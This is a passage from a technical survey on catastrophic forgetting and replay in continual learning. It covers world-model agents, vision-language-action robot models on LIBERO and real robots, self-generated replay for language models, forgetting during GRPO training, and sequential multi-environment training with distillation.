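*Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRAGO, which develops this kind of replay for cases where privacy or storage limits rule out storing old data. A small generator produces situations and actions like those of earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old world model predicts what would follow. The new world model trains on these generated steps along with real ones. DRAGO also rewards the agent for visiting places that the old model predicts well and the current one does not, which provides fresh data about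 what the current model is forgetting. It kept more knowledge than standard world-model agents in grid worlds and simulated movement tasks. However, all its tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in rewards and starting points, and its generator's errors can accumulate, as in other generative replay.

Liu and colleagues avoid both the buffer and the learned policy. Their world model passes each situation and action x through fixed random connections to get a long list of features φ(x), and only the final layer of weights W learns. The best weights have an exact formula:

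W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹ B

Here A is the sum of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all past steps, B is the sum of φ(x)yᵀ, where y is the change in the situation after that step, and I is the identity matrix. A larger λ penalises large weights less. Each new step adds a term to A and B, whose dimensions stay fixed, so the formula gives the same weights as training on all past data at once. To save computation, the agent updates only the weights linked to the features that the latest step activates, which approximates the full solution.

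The agent chooses actions by simulating many action sequences in the world model, refining the best ones, and carrying out the first action of the best final sequence. It outperformed agents with deep world models and several remedies for forgetting on a set of simulated robot tasks. It has no policy to forget, but someone must supply the reward function for each task, and the fixed features are much less flexible than those a deep network learns.

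## Experiments with pretrained robot models

The game-playing and control agents in the last two sections started from random weights, but many robot developers now start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot movements. A network that can already recognise bowls and stoves may need only small weight changes to learn a new task. If so, it should forget less and need fewer stored examples.

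### How these models learn new tasks

Developers build a VLA model by adding an action head, which produces movements, to a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. They then train it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, typically recordings of a person controlling the robot. The model learns to imitate the demonstrator, as training reduces the difference between their actions at each recorded moment, or frame. To teach the model a new task, developers continue training it, or fine-tune it, on demonstrations of that task.

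Replay is simpler in imitation learning than in reinforcement learning. The demonstrator's action in a stored frame stays correct however much the policy changes, and forgetting one skill doesn't reduce the data for learning others.

Most tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial the robot picks up the same bowl from different places, and in LIBERO-Object it puts different groceries in a basket. LIBERO-Goal gives ten instructions in the same scene, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks in different scenes. *DRAP* (2026) cites results for the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 97.1% success with a separate copy for each suite and 96.8% with one copy trained on all four suites together, so one network has enough capacity for all 40 tasks.

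### LIBERO results at three buffer sizes

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, compared two VLA models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three small policies. The VLA models have about three billion weights each. The small policies have 15 to 26 million and learned from scratch, apart from a frozen language encoder. Each model learned the ten tasks of a suite in turn, and from the second task on, half of its training data came from a replay buffer.

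The sample size in this study is the number of randomly chosen frames the buffer keeps for each old task. Sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 are about 0.2%, 2% and 20% of a task's data. The buffer grows with the number of tasks, so at a sample size of 100 it holds 900 frames by the tenth task.

The forgetting measure, negative backward transfer, is a task's success rate just after training on it minus its average success rate at all later checkpoints. If success is 0.9 at first and then 0.7 and 0.5 after the next two tasks, forgetting is 0.3. The forgetting score in earlier sections subtracts only the success rate at the final checkpoint, which would give 0.4.

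The table averages the results for the three suites other than LIBERO-10.

| Policy | Success just after learning (size 100) | Forgetting, size 10 | Forgetting, size 100 | Forgetting, size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Small transformer | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
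| Small vision transformer | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The first column, which the paper calls the average success rate, must measure success just after learning, because GR00T also scores about 0.94 at a sample size of 10, despite losing most of its skills. Subtracting forgetting from success gives a rough estimate of each model's later success rate. At a sample size of 100, the estimate is 0.72 for Pi0, 0.76 for GR00T and 0.12 to 0.25 for the small policies. At a sample size of 10, it is 0.2 to 0.26 for the VLA models and 0.06 or less for the small policies.

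Pretraining makes a small buffer more useful, but it does not remove the need for one. On LIBERO-Object, GR00T's forgetting was 0.75 both with ten frames per task and with no replay. Elastic Weight Consolidation did no better. LIBERO-10 needed more storage than the other suites. With 100 frames per task, forgetting was 0.23 for Pi0 and 0.53 for GR00T, and it took 1,000 frames to bring both close to zero.

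The VLA models are also more than 100 times larger than the small policies, which could explain part of the difference. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Pi0 architecture from scratch. With 1,000 frames per task it hardly forgot anything, but its success just after learning averaged 0.66, compared with 0.86 for the fully pretrained version. Larger networks trained from scratch also forgot less than smaller ones. Size alone seems to reduce forgetting when the buffer is large, while pretraining helps the model learn each task and reduces forgetting when the buffer is small.

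Pretrained models also relearned quickly. After training on another task, Pi0 needed 6% to 11% of the original training steps to return to its best performance on the old one, while the small transformer needed 33% to 187%. However, the models relearned with all the old task's demonstrations, which a trainer with a small buffer would not have.

### When an old instruction triggers a new goal

After learning a new task, these models can perform it even when instructed to do an old one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, taught a VLA model to put a bowl on a stove and then to put it on a cabinet, with 100 stored frames from the first task. Before training on the second task, the model succeeded at the first in 43 and 39 of 50 trials in two training runs. After that training, when given the first task's instruction, the model put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49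 of 50 trials.

Replaying the same frames more often didn't solve the problem. Over ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, the model's final success rate was 44% with ordinary replay and 42% with twice as many replayed frames per step. The stored frames cover few of the situations the robot meets, and the loss doesn't directly control how the model responds to an old instruction in the other situations. Chen and colleagues compared the model's outputs before and after the second task and found that the outputs had changed 22 and 68 times as much on frames outside the buffer as on stored ones.

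The remedy pairs images from the current task with instructions from old tasks, and trains the model to match the actions that a copy frozen before the new task would take. This distillation on new inputs needs no extra frames from old tasks. The table shows success after all ten tasks, averaged over three suites, with 100 stored frames per old task.

| VLA model | Replay only | Replay and distillation |
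|---|---|---|
| QwenVLA | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| Pi0.5 | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 72.5% | 92.6% |

QwenVLA, which starts from a vision-language model with no robot pretraining, did worst with replay alone. This agrees with the LIBERO results above, but the three models also differ in other ways. Storing the model's old outputs along with the frames, as Dark Experience Replay does, raised QwenVLA's score only to 55.8%, probably because the stored outputs add no new situations. The better method makes each training step take about 1.7 times as long.

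Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to put an orange on a cutting board, move sliced fruit to a plate, and then put an orange in a bowl. With ordinary replay and 100 stored frames per task, which is less than seven seconds of movement at 15 actions per second, success on the first task fell from 90% to 20%. In 12 of 20 trials, the robot took the orange towards the bowl instead. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, final averages were only 23.6% for replay alone and 32.0% with distillation. Even the last task learned reached only 46% and 44%, respectively, so forgetting wasn't the only problem.

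Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* that a few pairs of tasks cause most of this forgetting. They trained policies on LIBERO-Goal in three task orders, without large-scale pretraining. The worst five of 80 task pairs lowered success by an average of 20%, while the other 75 had almost no effect. For example, after learning to put the bowl on the plate, the robot often grabbed the bowl when told to put the cream cheese in it.

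In such pairs, the old and new tasks look alike to the network but require different actions. Du and colleagues identified the old frames closest to these conflicts. When they excluded the top 10% of them before filling a buffer of 1,000 frames, forgetting rose more than 4.5-fold. Reserving a tenth of a small buffer for such frames cut forgetting in the worst pairs by 63%. However, the method searches all the old data each time a new task arrives, so it reduces replay but not storage.

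Near-zero forgetting can be misleading because the usual tests repeat the conditions in the stored demonstrations. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) reproduced Pi0's results with 1,000 frames per task and got forgetting between −0.04 and 0.03 on the four suites. When they changed the lighting, camera angle, object layout, wording of the instruction and other details, forgetting rose to 0.40 to 0.48 on three suites and 0.16 on LIBERO-10, and success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. The study used one model and one seed, but the gap is large and resembles the overfitting to stored examples in image classification.

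### Replaying whole episodes on real robots

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) kept the total buffer size fixed. They taught Pi0.5 five single-arm tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, with 500 demonstrations each. Separately, they taught it five two-arm tasks, such as folding a T-shirt, with 300 demonstrations each.

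Their buffer stores whole demonstrations, or episodes. It holds 20% as many episodes as one task has, shared equally among the old tasks. For the single-arm tasks, that is 100 episodes after the first task, 50 per task after the second and 20 per task (4% of each task's episodes) after the fifth. When a new task enters the buffer, the trainer discards randomly chosen episodes from the others. A fifth of the training batches come from the buffer.

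The table shows scores out of 100, with partial credit for partly completed tasks. The change in old tasks compares their scores at the end with their scores just after the model learned them.

| Training | Single-arm, final average | Single-arm, change in old tasks | Two-arm, final average | Two-arm, change in old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
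| In turn, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks at once | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| Separate model per task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |

Without replay, the model ended with scores of 20 for stacking bowls and zero for hanging up a cup, the first two single-arm tasks, but with replay it retained both. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real-world data cause more forgetting than simulations had suggested. However, the near-zero forgetting in simulation was in models trained with replay. Without it, Pi0 and GR00T lost 0.70 and 0.75 on LIBERO-Object, a loss about as severe as the one on real-world data.

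Replay also beat training on all tasks at once with the same number of steps. On the single-arm tasks, about 13 points of replay's 15-point lead came from pressing a button, where it scored 100 and the jointly trained model scored 33. All the runs used one seed, so this is weak evidence that learning tasks in turn is better in general.

Further tests varied the buffer size and the replay share. Cutting the buffer budget from 20% to 2% caused no average loss on old tasks, although the buffer held only two episodes of each by the fifth task. At 0.2%, which left one episode per task, performance on old tasks fell by about nine points. Reducing the replay share did more harm than shrinking the buffer. Performance on old tasks fell by 21 points when 5% of batches came from the buffer. It rose by nine points when half did, but new tasks became harder to learn.

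Two episodes can contain more frames than the 100 per task that failed to protect the orange task. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so two ten-second episodes would contain 600 frames and show the task from start to finish. The tasks were also easier to tell apart, because no two of the five asked the robot to do different things with the same object. A drawback of storing whole episodes is that neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Du and colleagues compared a fixed buffer of whole episodes with a buffer of individual frames that they redrew for every new task. Average forgetting was similar, but worst-case forgetting was 25% lower with individual frames.

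Forgetting also came from changes in the scale of the robot's actions. Trainers usually rescale each task's movements to a standard range, so an output of 0.5 might mean 5 cm in one task and 1 cm in the next. When the scale changes, even an unchanged network will move the robot the wrong distance. Keeping the first task's scale for the whole sequence worked best. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier LIBERO studies calculated the scale from all the tasks in advance, which a trainer can't do without knowing the future tasks.

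### ACCRUE and the effect of a larger memory

*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning to continual training of a VLA model. For each new task, the method fine-tunes the VLA on demonstrations of all tasks so far and then freezes it. The frozen model outputs movements, a small actor network adjusts them, and a critic network estimates how well the adjusted movements will work. The actor and critic carry over from task to task.

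The buffer keeps the last N training episodes of each completed task. The critic learns only from the current task. The actor learns the current task from the critic, and keeps its old skills by matching the previous actor's outputs on the stored episodes. On three simulated assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and threading a nut, forgetting was 0.07 with this method, 0.43 with no replay, and 0.52 with ordinary replay, which also applied the reinforcement-learning losses to old episodes.

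Replay can therefore fail because of how the trainer uses the data. With few old episodes, the critic's estimates for old tasks become unreliable, and an actor that follows them changes behaviour that was working. Protecting only the actor also worked better in Continual World.

Kim and colleagues then varied N for one ordering of the three assembly tasks. Learning speed is the average success rate during training on each new task.

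| Episodes kept per old task | Forgetting | Learning speed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| 20 | 0.093 | 0.844 | 0.869 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.838 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.925 |
| 200 | 0.043 | 0.842 | 0.903 |

Buffers of 10 to 20 episodes were too small, and 100 to 200 worked best, but final success fell by about two points from 100 to 200. The paper doesn't explain the drop. One possible cause is that a larger buffer holds older episodes, from when the actor was less skilled and met situations that the finished policy rarely does. Half of each actor update comes from the buffer regardless of its size, so doubling the buffer also halves the time spent on each stored episode. A larger buffer could also slow new learning by constraining the actor more tightly, but the reported learning speeds show no steady decline.

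The drop may also be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, the same method with 100 episodes on the same task order has a final success of 0.961 instead of 0.925, a difference larger than the drop. The proofs that more replay can increase forgetting concern linear models, so they don't show whether it did so here. The safest reading is that the benefit of more replay levels off at around 100 episodes in this test.

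In sequences of three and five assembly tasks, 20 episodes per task were enough for a real robot to succeed at least 18 times out of 20 on every earlier task. Kim and colleagues penalised departures from the VLA model's proposals 100 times as strongly on the real robot as in simulation, so the actor probably had less learned behaviour of its own to forget.

Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than imitation. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLA models on LIBERO tasks one after another, using on-policy reinforcement learning and no replay. They changed the weights only through small added matrices (low-rank adaptation). Average forgetting was one percentage point or less on three suites, and replaying expert demonstrations did not help. However, the models already succeeded in 56% to 83% of trials before this training. When Kim and colleagues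 applied the method to their simulated assembly tasks with limited practice, the model forgot little but ended at 0.59, below the 0.69 of the VLA model without reinforcement learning.

### From ten tabletop tasks to many environments

In all of the studies, fine-tuning only on new demonstrations erases earlier skills, even in large pretrained models. The studies differ on how much old data to store, partly because they measure it in different units (frames, episodes or a percentage of a task's data) and partly because their tasks differ. A hundred frames may be plenty when tasks involve different objects, but far too few when two instructions ask for different actions in the same scene.

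None of these sequences has more than ten tasks, and each uses a single robot in similar surroundings. The tests therefore provide little evidence about limited capacity, or about environments with different kinds of input and reward. Some of the resistance to forgetting may also come from earlier exposure to the test tasks, since Zhu and colleagues note that the data used to pretrain VLA models often include the standard ones.

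Most of the buffers also grow with the number of tasks. Only the real-robot study by Zhu and colleagues kept the total fixed. With a hundred single-arm tasks, its 100-episode buffer would hold one episode per task, which already led to a nine-point loss with four old tasks. Each old task would also get only about ten of the 5,000 training steps for a new task, compared with 250 when there were four.

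The same study comes closest to testing different environments, because one of its sequences alternates between one-arm and two-arm tasks. A 20% replay share had worked in the separate sequences, but here it led to severe losses on two-arm tasks, apparently because training with one arm suppressed the outputs for the other. Zhu and colleagues raised the share to 30% and drew two-arm episodes twice as often, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points. They could choose these settings after seeing which old tasks had lost performance, which is practical with ten tasks but much harder with a hundred.

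## Controlled experiments with language models

Pretrained robot models still need stored demonstrations to keep their old skills, but a language model can write some of its own replay data because it learned to produce text in pretraining. Researchers have tested how well this works and how much language models forget when they train in one environment after another.

### Replay text that the model writes itself

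A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token a probability of coming next, and pretraining raises the probability of the token that actually follows in a very large body of text. Developers who later train the model on something new often can't replay that text, because it is too large or because its owner hasn't released it. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests a substitute that needs no stored text:

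1. Before training on the new data, the trainer freezes a copy of the model.
2. The copy receives only a marker that opens a document. It writes from there, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. The trainer adds the resulting text to the training data through a second loss term, with a strength λ.

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

The small transformer in the theory section retained its ability to do four algorithmic tasks because, before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated new examples of the earlier ones.

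The replay loss can take two forms. Next-token training raises the probability of each token in the copy's text. The alternative penalises the KL divergence between the copy's probabilities and the current model's probabilities at each position. Suppose both models give three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the copy samples the second token, next-token training raises that token's probability and lowers the other two, although the current model already matches the copy. These changes cancel out over many samples, so both losses have the same gradient on average. But the KL penalty has no gradient while the two models match, which makes it much less noisy in small batches.

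The researchers pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the new material well but forgot much of the old. It forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replay text came from the original data or from the model itself, and next-token replay was only slightly worse. With low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, the model learned less and forgot more.

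They also taught Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights. Nobody has a representative list of user messages covering everything the model learned, so the researchers gave it only the opening marker. It then wrote text like its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper and some Python code. They measured forgetting as lost accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to the model's own text or to another model's pretraining data. Next-token replay of the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it taught Llama a new style of text.

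Replay also made training faster. A low learning rate (step size) reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Replay allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting.

Most of these experiments involve only one new task. With many environments, text that a model generates from only a start marker would rarely include a particular game or coding test, so a trainer would probably have to store at least some prompts from each environment. Errors could also build up as each model trains on the previous model's output, as in other forms of generative replay.

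### A model with no room left

Replay can't prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. The same researchers pretrained models with six million weights on mixtures of English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. They pretrained one model on about 120 million tokens, or 20 per weight, and another on 100 billion, or 17,000 per weight.

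The model with less pretraining improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the other could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. The strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two languages, which is the compromise between conflicting environments described in the theory section. In a further test, every model reached a target loss in Spanish when the penalty was weak, but the heavily trained ones forgot much of their English. When the penalty was strong, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

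Earlier estimates put the capacity of language models at two to four bits per weight, so six million weights would hold at most 3 MB. Developers who want the best result for a given amount of computation train on about 7 to 20 tokens per weight, which leaves plenty of spare capacity. However, some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight because small models cost less to run. These models may have little room for additional environments.

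In the tests on mathematical text, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but adding replay reduced forgetting far more than adding weights. The researchers mostly used models with at most 46 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it directly.

### Forgetting within a single environment

A language model can also forget while it trains on one fixed set of problems. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trace this to how reinforcement learning selects its own data. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times and a program checks the answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage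 of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The prompts that contribute to training therefore change as the model improves, even if the trainer always draws them at random from the same list. Problems that the model has mastered stop contributing, so training no longer protects those skills from later updates. A badly forgotten problem may also never start contributing again, because if the model solves it 1% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a correct answer.

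Average accuracy can hide this, so Shen and colleagues track each prompt separately. Let m(q, t) be the probability of solving prompt q at checkpoint t, and m*(q, t) the highest value it has reached so far. Two averages over all prompts then describe the run:

attained gain = average of [m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)]

unrecovered loss = average of [m*(q, t) − m(q, t)]

The overall improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose the model's success rate goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and then to 0.4 on one prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.8 on another. Average accuracy is 0.6 at both later checkpoints, so the model appears stable. But the unrecovered loss at the end is 0.25, because the success rate on the first prompt has fallen by 0.5 and the loss is averaged over both prompts.

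To isolate the effect of data order, Shen and colleagues ran GRPO and saved every answer with a positive advantage. They then trained two new copies of the starting model to imitate those answers in a single pass, one in the order the GRPO run had produced them and the other in shuffled order. The table gives results in percentage points for logic puzzles, competition maths and short programming problems. The last two columns show the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

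| Problems and model | Unrecovered loss, time order | Unrecovered loss, shuffled | Accuracy, time order | Accuracy, shuffled | Solved in 64 attempts, time order | Solved in 64 attempts, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 51.9 | 59.4 |
| Maths, Llama3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 21.5 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 |
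| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 77.6 | 79.3 |

Both copies trained on the same answers with the same settings, so only the order can explain the difference in forgetting. Time order caused more forgetting in all six tests, but it also led to a higher attained gain in all six and higher final accuracy in two. A plausible reason is that the last answers in time order come from the strongest version of the model.

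The result resembles the interference between stages of one Atari game, where the agent's own progress also changed its data.

### Replaying past successes

Shuffling is impossible in a real run because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues therefore tried replay, first in the imitation experiment and then in reinforcement learning. In the imitation experiment, they paired each batch of new answers with an equal number of earlier ones. Unrecovered loss fell in all six tests, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, and the models solved more problems when given 64 attempts at each, but accuracy on a single attempt fell in three of the six.

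In reinforcement learning, the researchers stored correct answers as the run produced them. At every step, they added a term with a weight of 0.1 to the objective to raise the probability of some stored answers. Imitating an answer known to be correct doesn't need the correction that CLEAR applies to old actions, so it can restore a solution that the model no longer produces.

Prompts were replayed more often if the model had recently done badly on them, since a random draw would mostly pick prompts the model already solves reliably. After each replay, a prompt's chance of being selected dropped to zero, then rose again over one pass through the data.

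Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight tests, and in all eight the model solved more problems within 64 attempts. On maths, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, had an unrecovered loss of 17.5 points without replay and 4.5 with it. Replay lowered its attained gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points but raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. Replay also kept training stable at two higher learning rates where ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed. A penalty for departing from the starting model was less reliable because it protects what the model could do at the start but not what it learned later.

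The exception was a set of puzzles in which letters stand for digits. With standard training, the model ended with almost no unrecovered loss (0.2 points, versus 1.7 with replay) but solved only 31.8% of the puzzles, versus 58.6% with replay. It had stopped learning within about 150 steps. Shen and colleagues explain that the model forgot solutions and so stopped producing correct answers to learn from. The scores also suggest that its answers lost variety. It solved 31.8% of the puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so it must have answered each puzzle correctly either nearly every time or never. Nearly every group of answers then had equal rewards, which left no advantages to learn from.

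All of these runs used models with at most eight billion parameters and one kind of problem at a time. They still show that a trainer can't assume all forgetting in a long run comes from a change of environment.

### Two studies of training across environments

Two studies from 2026 trained language models in several environments in sequence and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without chat training, in four stages: competition maths, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop with up to fifteen tools, and following precise instructions. The table shows test scores after each stage.

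| Last stage completed | Maths | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The e-commerce stage erased nearly all the model's gains in maths and search scores. The search score then rose from 14.6 to 33.5 in the next stage, which contained no search tasks, so the model must have kept much of its search skill in its weights even when it scored close to the untrained model.

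Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one text-based environment until it stopped improving and then on another. They did this for all 20 ordered pairs of five environments: WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (a search task), TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world). The score is the average success rate over eight attempts at each test task. The last two columns summarise how the first environment's score changed after training on each of the other four.

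| First environment | Untrained | After its own training | Lowest score after a second environment | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | 85.1 | −0.6 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | 42.9 | −0.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | 71.6 | −5.9 |
| AlfWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | 85.6 | −3.2 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 | +0.7 |

Without replay, the average drop over all 20 pairs was two points. The largest drop was just over nine points, when the model trained on SearchQA after TextCraft. Xi and colleagues also trained the model on all five environments in sequence, in a few orders. It ended up performing about as well as a model trained on a mixture of all five, although AlfWorld and SearchQA lost relatively more over the longer sequences.

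### Why the results differ

The difference in forgetting between the two studies remains after allowing for differences in their tests. Wang and colleagues found that one further stage of training removed about 96% of the model's improvement in search over the untrained model. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, training on a second environment never removed more than about a fifth of the improvement in the first.

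The type of training is the most likely cause. Xi and colleagues used only reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues began the search and e-commerce stages with supervised training on successful examples, because a model without chat training didn't know how to call the tools. They found that supervised training changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. They also took answers written by the model after the maths stage, and checked how often each later model still ranked the same next token first. At positions where the maths model had been uncertain on a set of science questions, agreement was as follows:

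| Last training completed | Agreement with the maths model |
|---|---|
| Supervised search training | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on search | 73.7% |
| Supervised e-commerce training | 69.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on e-commerce | 69.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on instructions | 68.4% |

Almost all of the change during the two tool-using stages came from supervised training. On-policy reinforcement learning also caused little forgetting in the robot experiments. But supervised training can't be the whole explanation, since the search stage also began with it and lowered the maths score by only 2.5 points.

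The starting models and environments differ as well. The chat model already succeeded at 27% to 67% of tasks, depending on the environment, and all five environments use the same pattern of reasoning, acting once and reading the result. The model without chat training had to learn each new way of interacting almost from scratch, and a long customer-service conversation with fifteen tools has little in common with a search query. The clash may therefore depend partly on how much the model still had to learn.

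Wang and colleagues tested only one order of stages, so they can't separate the effect of e-commerce training from the effect of its position in the sequence. Order made a difference in the other study, where the TextCraft score fell nine points after training on SearchQA but only four after training on WebShop.

Xi and colleagues also found larger losses in environments the model had not trained on. The model scored 72.9 in BabyAI after training on AlfWorld, but further training on WebShop reduced this to 49.7, below the untrained model's 67.0. Training on BabyAI alone cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent learning to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI gives at every step. The resistance to forgetting therefore applies to skills the model had just practised, but not to everything it could do beforehand.

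Only Xi and colleagues compared sequential training with joint training. Wang and colleagues compared it with four separate experts, one for each stage, which can't show whether a single model of that size could learn everything at once. Their attempts to repair the final model suggest that it could hold most of it:

| Model | Maths | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
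| Then distilled from the model saved after each stage | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Then trained on saved answers from the experts | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the saved models' weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Shared model with a small add-on for each stage | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| Four separate experts | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

On-policy distillation recovered most of the lost maths and search performance but lowered the e-commerce score by about two points. Training on saved answers did better on search but erased most of the instruction-following skill, which again fits the pattern that supervised training overwrites more. The add-ons avoid overwriting by keeping tasks separate, as PackNet does for robots, but the system must select the right add-on for each task.

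Neither study changed one factor at a time. A direct test would repeat the e-commerce stage from the same saved model with and without supervised training. That may not be feasible with this model, which produced more and more badly formatted and unfinished answers when Wang and colleagues skipped supervised training on search tasks.

### Replay through distillation

Repairing a model at the end of training requires a saved copy from every stage or the original experts. Developers of several released models use a final distillation stage of this kind. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) tests whether keeping only the latest model and the old prompts works as well.

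A 1.5-billion-parameter student model learned five domains in turn (logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following), each from an expert available only during that stage. While learning each later domain, the student also answered prompts from earlier ones, and a frozen copy of it from the end of the previous stage scored those answers token by token. The replay buffer stored only prompts, not answers, and held about 2,700 by the final stage.

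Qiu compared two replay budgets. The shared budget divided a total of seven replay steps per stage among the earlier domains. The fixed share gave each earlier domain seven replay steps per stage.

| Training | Replay or repair steps | Points gained over no replay |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, shared budget | 28 | 3.8 |
| Replay, fixed share | 70 | 5.8 |
| Final repair from all saved models | 35 or 70 | 5.9 |
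| All domains at once | – | 6.2 |

The scores average 14 tests, and differences below about half a point are within the noise, so a fixed share did about as well as keeping every saved model. The shared budget did worse because it hardly replayed the later domains. Logic had 16 replay steps over the whole run, while safety had only one. Under the shared budget, matching the student's internal activity to that of its earlier copy, in addition to matching output probabilities, added about one point.

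The fixed share gets expensive as domains accumulate. With b replay steps per earlier domain and K domains, the total is

b · K(K − 1) / 2

Giving each earlier domain a fixed share of b = 7 replay steps per stage takes 70 steps for five domains, compared with 104 steps on new material. For a hundred domains it would take 34,650, against about 2,100 on new material. A budget of seven steps per stage shared among all earlier domains would stay small, but in the last stage it could reach at most seven of the 99 earlier domains. The fixed share also lowered the score on the newest domain, as more replay usually does.

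Saving every model may be cheaper. A hundred copies of an eight-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight take up 1.6 TB, which would cost about $32 a month at the storage price Prabhu and colleagues used. Qiu's method is most useful when the earlier experts and saved models are gone, for instance when a developer extends a model that someone else released.

The test was also fairly easy. All five experts came from the same student, and their weights differed from the student's by at most 0.5%. Merging the experts' weights with a standard method, without any training, beat every trained model by more than three points, so the domains can't have conflicted much. Merging them one stage at a time produced a much less safe model, which responded safely to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

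### Adjusting the replay share during training

Neither of Qiu's budgets depends on how much the student has forgotten. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the replay share according to measured forgetting. They studied continued pretraining, in which a model trains on a large amount of new text, here legal documents or German.

At each step the trainer draws twice as many candidate texts as the batch can hold, half new and half old, and gives each one a score:

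score of a new text = current loss − loss of a specialist

score of an old text = current loss − loss of the original model

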